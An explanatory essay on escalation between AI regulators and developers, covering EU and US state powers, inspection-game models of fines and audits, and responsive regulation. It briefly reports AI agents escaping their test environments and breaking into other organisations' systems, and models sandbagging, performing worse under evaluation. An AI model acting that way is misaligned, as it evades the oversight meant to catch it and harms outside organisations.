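# Escalation between AI regulators and AI developers under inspection and restriction

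## What escalation is, and what each side can do

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report on the risks of their models. The European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to question developers, test their models and, in extreme cases, take a model off the market. Often a company answers the questions and the matter ends, but sometimes it resists, the government takes a stronger measure, and the company resists harder.

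In a hypothetical escalation, a regulator asks a developer for the records of its safety tests on a new chatbot. The developer sends part of them. The regulator orders an audit, in which outside specialists will read the developer's files on its premises. The developer sues to stop the audit. The regulator suspends the chatbot until the court rules.

Escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other's last move with a more damaging or more coercive one. Bartos and Wehr, who write on the sociology of conflict, distinguish it from other conflict processes by the interaction between the contestants. A single sanction is therefore not escalation if the developer misses a deadline, receives a fine and pays it without retaliating. Ordinary disagreement is not escalation either, as when the developer thinks a request is far too broad, says so, and settles with the regulator on a shorter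 list. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, separates the perception of opposed interests from the open fight that may follow, and names the alternatives to fighting, which are to yield, do nothing, or look for a solution that both sides can accept.

A penalty that rises while the developer puts up with it is harder to classify. An example is a daily fine that doubles every week until the missing records arrive. Pruitt would count this as unilateral escalation. His own example is the chair of a meeting who suggests a return to the topic, then demands it, then pounds on the table. But only the regulator is escalating, and the developer can end the escalation by handing over the records. A conflict spiral, as Pruitt calls it, has no such built-in way to end, because each side's action gives the other a new grievance and a reason to retaliate. He illustrates it with a Kentucky coal mine where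 miners staged 27 wildcat strikes between 1978 and 1980. Management fired miners and took the union to court, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. The strikes went on, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed.

Pruitt notes that most escalation sequences subside fairly quickly, but in those that run out of control, each side tends to see the other as the aggressor and itself as merely defending. This applies easily to the invented case, where the regulator sees the missing records as concealment and an audit as the least it can do, while the developer sees the audit as a search for anything it can be faulted for and its lawsuit as self-defence. The University of Oregon's *Social Conflict*, a set of teaching notes, adds that the issues multiply and become more general as a conflict escalates. Here, a quarrel about some test records has become one about whether the regulator may audit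 the company at all. The analogy is limited because Pruitt draws on strikes, marriages and wars, whereas a regulator usually has a legal duty to act and a court stands above both parties.

### The regulator's measures

Inspection means any check by or for a regulator: a request for information, an audit, a site visit or an evaluation of a model. Restriction means a measure that limits what a developer may do, such as suspending a product or limiting its access to computing power ("compute"). A fine is neither, because the developer loses money but no one checks its files or limits its product. The measures differ in how much they intrude on the company and in how much of their effect a regulator can reverse if they turn out to be a mistake.

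| Measure | How far it intrudes | How much the regulator can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Slightly: staff gather documents, and the company words its own answers | Most of it, unless a secret leaks from the file |
| Audit | Deeply: outsiders read internal records and interview staff | The regulator can correct a wrong report, though customers may remember the first version |
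| Model access | Deeply: evaluators run their own tests, sometimes on the model's inner workings | Access ends on a set date, but the testers keep what they learned |
| Product suspension | Barely into the files, heavily into sales | The order can end overnight; customers who switched may stay away |
| Compute limit | Into what the company can build next, including models it has not released | The chips can come back, the lost months of training cannot |
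| Fine | Barely | Nearly all of it: a court can order repayment |

A move that ranks high in one column can rank low in the other, so there is no single order from mild to severe. A large fine makes headlines but is the easiest measure to undo. A request for information seems like the mildest step a regulator can take, yet a developer that fears a leak may resist it more than the fine. Each side can easily misjudge how severe its own move seems to the other.

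Inspection also burdens developers that have nothing to hide. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation with one regulator, assumes that commissioning an audit cuts the developer's research efficiency by 15 percent for three rounds, and that a sanction lowers both its efficiency and its funding. These numbers were chosen to make the simulation run and are not measurements, but the direction of the effects seems right.

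The Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots), has much of this range of powers. It begins with requests for information and can evaluate a model itself if the answers fall short, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, put restriction, withdrawal and recall at the far end of the range.

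### The developer's responses

A developer's options sort best by whether it acts in the open and whether the law allows the act.

| | Open | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | Complying; negotiating over scope; appealing, suing, criticising, lobbying; leaving the jurisdiction | Rearranging the business so that fewer rules apply; moving work to less visible systems |
| **Unlawful** | Refusing a binding order and saying so; selling a suspended product | Leaving facts out of a required reply; misreporting test results; deleting logs |

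Contestation is open, lawful opposition to a measure through the appeals, lawsuits, public criticism and lobbying in the first cell. Exit is withdrawing a product from a jurisdiction or moving the company out of it, and a developer can threaten exit long before it leaves. Evasion is hidden non-compliance, such as concealing facts from an inspector or misreporting them. A developer may resist in any of these ways because it expects to gain from it, or out of defiance, because it considers the regulator unfair or illegitimate.

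People tend to forget that companies can respond to regulation in ways that are hidden but lawful. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes how regulated companies respond to growing obligations by reducing their formal exposure without reducing the harm, shifting functions to another organisation or country, passing risk on to downstream users, and replacing a regulated practice with a similar but less visible one. The paper treats these responses as rational adaptation rather than misconduct. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies a gap that allows this. The California and New York laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could therefore keep its strongest model in-house, decide that the use is not extensive, and tell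 nobody, without breaking a clear rule.

In the invented case, the developer may have sent a partial reply because it withheld some documents on legal advice, read the request narrowly, quietly dropped the worst results, or didn't know that further records existed. Unless the developer states what it is holding back and why, the regulator receives the same folder in all four cases, although only the third is plainly evasion. An audit would be a fair response to evasion, but it would needlessly provoke a company that had made an honest mistake.

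### Why AI makes the relation difficult

Every regulator knows less than the company it regulates, but the gap in AI is unusually wide. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders cannot rebuild a state-of-the-art model to check, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Going to court does not close the gap by itself. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between developers and parties seeking evidence from them, including the model itself, its usage logs and the infrastructure for analysing it.

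The gap is widest for models used only inside the company, because they don't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that public products do. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem that results. A regulator must establish that a developer or system falls under its authority before it can demand information, but it can't yet demand the facts that would establish this (how much compute went into training, what the model can do, who uses it). New York's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run. Both states also require quarterly risk summaries on internal use, but not the test data behind them, so officials largely have to trust the company's description.

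None of this requires bad faith. In the summer of 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission asked both companies further questions in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that every company had answered the Commission's earlier round of questions. So a regulator can receive answers to all its questions and still not know what happened,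 and the developer may not know either.

Even with full access to a model, two competent teams could disagree about whether it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current evaluation methods unreliable because test scores predict real-world behaviour poorly and, in experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. This unreliability raises the chance of a wrongful finding, meaning a sanction or adverse finding against a developer that had complied, and also the chance that a dangerous model passes.

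The best models also improve markedly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and implement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that even an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, though no single change looked large enough to report. This hurts both sides in a dispute. The developer can truthfully say that the regulator is objecting to a model that no longer exists. The regulator has a reason to skip the gentler steps, because it knows that a slow procedure will end in an outdated finding.

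Much of what inspectors want to see is also a trade secret. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, including intellectual property and model security, but notes that secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is protecting legitimate interests or hiding such use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, find systemic opacity in the industry and recommend a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more information and third parties check it.

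Controlled access to sensitive material weakens the case for refusing an inspection on grounds of secrecy. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show such material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms, and they suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive files on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise argues that redaction and secure auditing can deal with most of the risk. The remaining question is how far the developer trusts the inspectors.

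Competition makes every delay more damaging. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that developers who hold a model back for more testing risk losing customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments have a similar worry about other countries. It also mentions firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. An audit that would be a nuisance in a slower industry can make an AI developer lose its lead, and a suspension gives that lead to a competitor that the regulator may not supervise.

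### When resistance is useful

The definition of escalation doesn't imply that the regulator is right. A government can order an audit because it misread the evidence, suspend a product to look firm after a scandal, or target foreign companies to protect its own. Developers' home governments openly make that last charge. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information. An accusation of bias doesn't prove anything about the merits of a case, but it could be true.

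Contesting an order exposes such errors. If the developer in the invented case sues, the regulator has to give a judge its reasons, and if they are poor, the audit stops for this company and probably for the next one. A developer that obeys a bad order without objecting leaves it standing as a precedent. Pruitt argues more generally that open conflict, in moderation, stops groups from deciding too early and forces each side to say which of its interests it really cares about. Some errors can be corrected before anyone sues. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards to keep them from influencing the conclusions.

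The same reasoning supports firm enforcement. A developer can also sue to keep a dangerous product on sale for another six months, and a regulator that backs off whenever a developer objects will soon face objections to everything. A year without disputes isn't necessarily a good sign. The developers may have complied, but they may also have hidden problems well, or the regulator may have begun to serve the industry it oversees (regulatory capture) and stopped asking questions.

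## The incentives to comply, cheat, fight or leave

Whether a year without detected violations means that a developer complied or that it hid its violations depends partly on what each side stands to gain. Inspection games model this situation, with one party deciding whether to break a rule and another deciding whether to check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s, from which it spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The simplest version fits a regulator and an AI developer fairly well, and it surprisingly implies that a heavier fine may not reduce violations at all.

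### The inspection game

Suppose the law requires certain safety tests before a release. The developer can run them all, or skip some and hide it. The regulator can inspect or not, and each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Skipping tests gains the developer 20 in saved time and money. An inspection always uncovers the violation, and the fine is 100, so a developer that cheats and is inspected ends up with minus 80. Each inspection reduces the regulator's payoff by 1, and catching a violation adds 10. The numbers are illustrative and have no unit.

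| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer −80, regulator 9 | Developer 20, regulator 0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply, inspectors would find nothing, and the regulator would stop inspecting to save money. Then the developer would cheat, and the regulator would start inspecting again. The only stable outcome is for the regulator to inspect at random and the developer to cheat at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behavior. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

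If q is the chance of an inspection, a developer that cheats expects 20 − 100q and one that complies gets 0, so the developer is indifferent when q = 20/100 = 0.2. If p is the chance of a violation, a regulator that inspects expects 10p − 1 and one that doesn't gets 0, so the regulator is indifferent when p = 1/10 = 0.1. In general, the inspection rate that makes the developer indifferent is the gain from a violation divided by the fine, and the violation rate that makes the regulator indifferent is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of catching a violation.

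The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. If a legislature doubles the fine to 200, the inspection rate halves to 0.1 and the violation rate stays at 0.1. The regulator saves money, but the public is slightly worse off because undetected violations rise from 8 percent of releases (0.1 × 0.8) to 9 percent (0.1 × 0.9).

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers. He blames the contrary intuition on what he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is to treat a rational opponent like the weather, as something that doesn't respond to what one does. Drivers who slow down, for example, give the police a reason to patrol less. He applies the argument to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between countries, and he shows that rewards for good behaviour, like penalties, reduce inspections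 without changing how often people break the rules. On his account, changing that frequency requires changing the payoffs of the agency that monitors them.

This may be the most useful part of the model for AI. If better tools halve the cost of an inspection to 0.5, the violation rate falls to 0.05. If an inspection costs 5, because evaluating an AI model takes specialists several weeks, the violation rate rises to 0.5. Above a cost of 10, the regulator never inspects and the developer always cheats, however large the fine. A government could therefore achieve more by spending money to make evaluations cheaper than by setting a new maximum penalty.

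### What the result assumes

Tsebelis shows that his equilibrium holds even if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, or gradually shifts towards whichever option has worked better so far. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reached the same result in two further models, one with incomplete information on both sides and one with more than two strategies. Tsebelis also accepts that a higher penalty can plausibly reduce violations in the short run, before the inspectors adjust. AI laws are so new that this short run may make up most of a developer's experience with them.

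A more important assumption in the game above is that the regulator gains the same 10 from a catch whatever the fine is. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading because the payoffs are not independent of each other, and gives tax evasion as the clear example. If the regulator keeps the fine, a catch is worth 110 to it when the fine is 100 and 210 when the fine is 200, so raising the fine from 100 to 200 cuts the violation rate from about 0.9 percent to about 0.5 percent. A regulator funded by its fines would therefore deter violations better, but it would also profit from findings against developers that had complied.

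The result also assumes that the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate in advance. If a statute fixes the rate at 0.21 and everyone knows it, a developer that cheats expects 20 − 21 = −1, so it complies every time. With the fine at 200, a rate of 0.11 is enough, so full compliance takes about half as many inspections. The commitment is politically difficult to keep, because inspectors will find nothing year after year and the finance ministry will question whether they are needed.

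### Laboratory tests

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who paid 5 points to check a possible thief and received 10 if they caught one. Each person played 30 rounds with changing partners, 15 with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25. One experiment raised the penalty halfway through and the other lowered it, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of practice.

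With these payoffs, the theory predicts theft half of the time under either penalty, and inspection 83 percent of the time under the lower penalty but 20 percent under the higher one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Predicted | Penalty raised midway | Penalty lowered midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
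| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than the model predicted. It also reduced theft, which the model rules out. Rauhut and Junker attribute both deviations to limited strategic reasoning, since people respond too much to their own payoffs and too little to their opponent's. When they simulated players whose decisions were about half calculation and half noise, the rates of inspection and theft came close to the human ones. They therefore conclude, in the paper's title, that penalties deter because people don't calculate the way the theory describes.

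That explanation is less reassuring when the regulated party is a large company. A person in a laboratory has a few seconds to decide and a few euros at stake. An AI developer can pay lawyers to study how often a regulator inspects and how it responds to what it finds, so the developer may come closer to the equilibrium than any participant in Leipzig did. No experiment in this literature has tested whether developers would.

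*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deter violations. Standard theory predicts this in the paper's version of the game, and also predicts that bonuses for compliant people will encourage violations. Both predictions hold whenever the money passes between the two players, because collecting a fine makes inspecting more attractive to the inspector and paying a bonus makes it less attractive. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, reports that employers and workers together earned 19 percent more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less than they did without fines.

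Some evidence counts against firmness. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let people steal from another participant and varied both the penalty and the chance of punishment. Except at very high levels of deterrence, people stole more when the deterrent was stronger. Selfish participants' behaviour was consistent with deterrence theory, so the increase must have come from the others. Defiance is one possible reason. Whatever the reason, the finding rules out the assumption that every increase in severity improves compliance.

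### Errors, exit and lawsuits

The basic game assumes that an inspection is always right and places no burden on the developer, and that the developer cannot leave. All three assumptions fail for AI, because evaluations can be wrong, audits take up staff time and developers can threaten to leave.

Suppose a regulator inspects with a fixed probability of 0.5, perhaps because the law prescribes an audit every other year. An inspection detects a real violation with probability 0.8 and makes a wrongful finding against a compliant developer with probability 0.05. Every inspection also costs the developer 5 in disruption. The market is worth 10 to the developer after the costs of compliance, cheating still adds 20, and leaving is worth 0. These numbers are again illustrative.

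| | Fine of 100 | Fine of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying, after compliance costs | 10 | 10 |
| Expected disruption (0.5 × 5) | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Expected wrongful fines (0.5 × 0.05 × fine) | −2.5 | −10 |
| **Honest developer's net result** | **5** | **−2.5** |
| Cheating developer's net result | −12.5 | −132.5 |

An honest developer nets 5 if the fine is 100, so it stays. If the fine is 400, it nets minus 2.5 despite having done nothing wrong, and would rather leave or fight. The heavier fine adds no useful deterrence, because cheating was already a losing choice at 100.

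Some fines in between deter cheating without driving out honest developers. Cheating stops paying at a fine of about 53, where the difference in expected fines reaches the gain of 20 (0.5 × 0.75 × 53 ≈ 20), and honest developers stay as long as the fine is below 300. This range narrows sharply as the rate of wrongful findings rises. If the rate is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the range runs only from about 62 to 100. Above a rate of about 0.22, no fine works, because any fine large enough to deter cheating also costs honest developers more than the market is worth to them. While AI evaluations remain as unreliable as they are now, a government should therefore worry about their accuracy before the size of fines.

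Heavy fines can still deter cheating without driving out honest developers. At a fine of 400 and an inspection rate of 0.15, the honest developer nets 6.25 and cheating still loses money. Heavy fines drive out honest developers when inspections are also frequent and sometimes wrong. A small company might still prefer the lighter fine, because a single wrongful penalty of 400 could bankrupt it even if it would profit on average. Developers that value the market more will tolerate much larger fines. If staying is worth 50 instead of 10, the honest developer will accept any fine below 1,900. How far AI companies can actually leave a large market is a separate question, and their threats to leave are not proof that they can.

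A developer can also stay and go to court. Suppose a lawsuit costs 50, and an innocent developer wins half the time while a guilty one wins one time in five. At a fine of 100, the innocent developer breaks even on suing, but the guilty one won't sue because it would spend 50 to recover an average of 20. At a fine of 400, the innocent developer expects to gain 150 and the guilty one 30, so both sue, and the regulator can no longer infer from a lawsuit whether a developer is guilty.

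Errors also change the regulator's behaviour. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a relative of the inspection game to train language models. One model, the solver, answers a problem and another, the auditor, decides whether to have the answer checked. They penalise the auditor for challenging a good answer. If the regulator above incurs a penalty of 5 for every inspection of a compliant developer, its indifference condition becomes 10p − 5(1 − p) − 1 = 0, and the violation rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The penalty might be a hostile headline or an angry minister. Political pressure on regulators to avoid bothering honest companies thus leads to more violations by others.

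Agarwal and colleagues also found that learning players in their game generally do not return to the mixed equilibrium after a disturbance. They therefore let a controller keep adjusting the rewards during training, and report up to 52 percent fewer hallucinations in programming tasks than with their best baselines. Their players are small neural networks and language models, so the experiment is not evidence about how companies behave. Still, the instability they found makes it less safe to assume that real inspection and violation rates will settle at the values in the formula.

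### Repeated dealings

Regulators and developers deal with each other repeatedly. In the 1980s the political scientist John Scholz modelled regulatory enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do well by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. The developer can comply in good faith or look for ways around the rules. The regulator can enforce the rules flexibly, overlooking small lapses, or strictly.

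With the usual illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3 if the developer acts in good faith and the regulator is flexible. If one side exploits the other's goodwill, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the developer evades and the regulator is strict, each gets 1. In a single round, the developer does better by evading and the regulator does better by being strict, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

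Repetition makes a different outcome possible through tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It works only if future payoffs matter enough. Let w be the weight on the future, so that a payoff in the next round counts w times as much as one now. A developer that cheats once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round it cooperates again while the regulator punishes it, so it gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once therefore has no net benefit if 3w is at least 2, so w must be at least 2/3. A weight of 1/2 is enough to deter a developer that plans to cheat forever, so it is harder to deter one that cheats once, accepts the punishment and returns to good standing.

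The weight also depends on how quickly the regulator responds. If each exchange takes a year, a developer that discounts the future by 3 percent a month has a weight of about 0.69, which is just enough for cooperation. If each exchange takes two years, the weight falls to 0.48 even though neither side has become less patient, and tit-for-tat no longer deters either form of cheating.

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a developer sends an incomplete folder because its staff didn't know that other records existed. The regulator reads this as concealment and is strict in the next round, while the developer is still cooperating. In the round after that, the developer retaliates and the regulator, having seen good faith, relents. They then keep taking turns punishing each other, and each can truthfully say that it is only responding. Each alternates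 between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 instead of the earlier 3. Another error may end the alternation or turn it into permanent hostility, at 1 each. If errors are rare but keep occurring, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 in the long run, the same as if each chose its moves by tossing a coin.

The standard remedy is to forgive some apparent offences. With a weight of 0.9 on the future, a regulator can let one in four go unpunished and still deter cheating, because the expected loss in the next round is 0.75 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.025, slightly more than the gain of 2. If both sides forgive at this rate, a feud that began with a misreading lasts for three retaliations on average. A regulator that is too lenient can be exploited. If it punishes only after two offences in a row, a developer can cheat every other round and average 4 per round. As the weight on the future falls, a regulator has to forgive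 less often to deter cheating.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues ran an experiment in which employers could sanction or reward workers after seeing how each round turned out (*Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game*). When employers could do this only after an inspection, sanctions and rewards were equally effective in reducing shirking. When they could also do it without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who had both options mostly used rewards. This suggests that a regulator that can offer rewards, such as faster approvals for developers with a good record, has an alternative to punishment. But employers and workers share interests more clearly than regulators and companies do, so the advantage of rewards may be smaller in AI regulation.

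Competition in AI can lower the weight a developer gives to future rounds. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead over its rivals may think it will soon no longer need the regulator's goodwill. If its ordinary weight is 0.9 and it sees a 30 percent chance in every round that the relationship will stop mattering, its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, below the threshold of 2/3. Any chance above about 26 percent breaks cooperation. The lead can also increase the immediate gain from cheating. If exploiting the regulator's trust is worth more than 6 instead of 5, tit-for-tat fails at every weight, because one round of punishment can't cancel the developer's gain. A developer that wrongly believes it is about to win the race will behave just as badly as one that is right.

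### Models built for AI

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users to the game and treats the regulator's diligence as something to explain. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better and don't need to work out an optimal strategy.

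In the basic version of the model, regulators always end up skimping on enforcement. They receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they have enforced anything, and enforcement costs money. The size of the penalty on developers makes no difference because it doesn't affect the regulator's income or costs. This result assumes that regulators care only about their budgets. That seems fair for private audit firms to which a government has delegated the work, which are among the regulators Alalawi and colleagues have in mind. A public authority with a legal mandate and parliamentary oversight has other reasons to act.

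One remedy in the model is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. Suppose, for illustration, that enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, punishing a developer costs it another 0.5, and the reward is 5.5. The reward minus the cost of punishing is then 5, so if all users adopt, enforcement is worthwhile as long as more than one developer in ten is violating (0.1 × 5 = 0.5). Below that, regulators earn too little from rewards to cover the cost of enforcement, and they slacken. If safe development costs 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5, developers comply as long as more than a third of regulators enforce. Doubling the penalty lowers that third to a sixth but leaves the one-in-ten threshold unchanged, which is Tsebelis's paradox in a model with three players.

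If users can see a regulator's record and adopt AI only where regulators do their job, a lax regulator loses its funding. Regulators then have a reason to enforce the rules even when every developer complies, provided that enforcement costs less than the funding it protects. But users would have to know which regulators are good, and even specialists find an AI regulator's record hard to judge.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the same game. Either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both since superseded, played all three roles for one round or ten. The prompt gave the payoffs, and the players could not communicate. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the evolutionary theory predicts. The remedy of informed users gave mixed results. In single-round games with GPT-4o, making trust depend on the regulator's reputation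 encouraged adoption, enforcement and safe development, but with Mistral Large trust stayed low. Across all the experiments, conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators defect. Because the results change with the choice of language model, a government can't learn much about companies from them. They would matter more if regulators or developers began to leave such decisions to AI agents.

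*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower model that covers only the duty of machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from an AI model that has already learned from it. Thorough unlearning makes the AI model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. An auditor can only use statistical tests to look for traces of the data. It chooses how many tests to run and, if the AI model fails any of them, fines the company and orders it to do the unlearning properly.

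Lin and colleagues find that an auditor may do best to inspect less as deletion requests increase. More requests make proper unlearning more costly, so the company unlearns less thoroughly, and the auditor needs fewer tests to detect sloppy work. They note that audits in China have declined while requests have grown, which is consistent with the finding, but a shortage of staff would explain it equally well. The finding is a reason not to measure a regulator's strictness by its number of inspections when assessing escalation.

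Their comparison of secret and announced inspections also shows the value of commitment. An auditor achieves more with its budget if it discloses its inspection policy in advance, for the same reason that a fixed rate of 0.21 worked above. In their simulations with real data, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent and the company's by up to 75 percent over an existing benchmark. The larger figure is a maximum and a ratio of abstract payoffs, so it is a poor guide to actual budgets. The more interesting result is that the company gains too. A regulator that publishes how often it will inspect, and keeps to it, can get more compliance with less to dispute, although surprise inspections may seem tougher.

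### Firms that comply without being forced to

In all these models, a company cheats when cheating pays. In the game at the start, for example, a developer facing a fine of 30 and an inspection rate of 0.2 would expect to pay 6 for a violation worth 20, so it would cheat every time. But in 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described evidence that companies often comply anyway. In what is called the Harrington paradox, American firms in the late 1970s and early 1980s largely complied with environmental rules, although inspections were rare, regulators seldom punished violators, and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of compliance.

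Harrington's own explanation still assumes that firms weigh costs against benefits, but it has regulators inspect past violators more often instead of choosing companies at random. Suppose that a caught developer pays the fine of 30 and then has an inspector in the building for twenty rounds, at a cost of 5 a round. Getting caught now costs 130 instead of 30, the expected cost of cheating is 26, and the developer complies. Most of the penalty comes from future scrutiny rather than the official fine. An AI regulator can use the same method by evaluating developers with bad records more often, but only if it has the staff to carry out the threat.

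Other explanations depart further from the theory. Firms may report their own violations because the regulator is lenient with those that do, or they may comply because they care about their image or think it right. Many people in AI companies say they worry about the risks of what they are building, so such motives are at least plausible. But outsiders can't easily verify them, and the race for a lead gives firms a reason to act against them.

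The paradox may be smaller than it looks. Norwegian inspections in 2001 found no serious violations but minor ones at about 80 percent of firms. This is roughly what we would expect if penalties deter violations, since Norway punishes serious violations severely and minor ones lightly. There are also few studies of the paradox, and they concern factories whose discharges an inspector can measure at the pipe. A government that relied on them to leave AI developers largely unsupervised would be taking a considerable risk. It would also be a mistake to assume that every developer is waiting for a chance to cheat. If some comply because they accept the rules as fair, a regulator that treats them as suspects could lose their voluntary compliance.

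## Graduated enforcement and the sense of unfair treatment

A regulator usually can't tell in advance which companies accept its rules and which only fear getting caught. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that it doesn't have to, because it can start by persuading everyone, get tougher with a company that keeps refusing, and relent once the company reforms. This approach, which they call responsive regulation, draws heavily on fieldwork by Braithwaite, a criminologist who interviewed executives and watched inspections in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes.

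### The enforcement pyramid

The regulator's measures form an enforcement pyramid that rises from persuasion to loss of licence, and the regulator moves up only when lower steps fail. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, an inspector first tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the licence, and finally revokes it. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom. The steps depend on the industry, and this list might suit workplace safety but not banking.

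A second pyramid applies to whole industries. At its base, the industry regulates itself. If that goes badly, each company has to write its own rules, which the government must approve and will enforce if the company doesn't. At the next level, the government writes the rules and can choose whether to punish violations. At the top, it has to punish them. An industry association that fears moving up a level has a reason to discipline members whose conduct could bring stricter regulation on the rest.

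Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes by habit will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also starts a cycle in which companies look for loopholes and the government writes narrower rules to close them. Eventually inspectors are checking small, visible violations and missing the larger problem. Ayres and Braithwaite add that detailed rules can't keep up where technology changes quickly, so the regulator has to rely on persuasion even more.

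Inspectors also learn more when they are friendly, and what they learn can become evidence for a later punishment. A coal mine's safety director would take an inspector aside, mention a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point him to the files that proved it. In American and Australian nursing homes, nearly every inspection team got a useful tip from a staff member.

Persuasion without a threat of punishment fails with companies that care only about money. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 percent was credible. This is one official's impression, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to punish the few that evade the rules, because honest companies don't want to lose business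 to cheats.

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe a regulator's harshest sanction is, the more cases it will settle with its mildest measures. They point to research on 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They call these agencies "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a bank but relied on informal talks. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not be used to measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers because the industry behaves well looks much like one that the industry has captured.

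Braithwaite later limited the claim. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) accepts that it fails as a general theory of social action, because the capacity for violence at the top can be counterproductive. The article cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. The claim may still hold for business, since revoking a licence is not violence, but one can't assume that a more frightening top step always helps.

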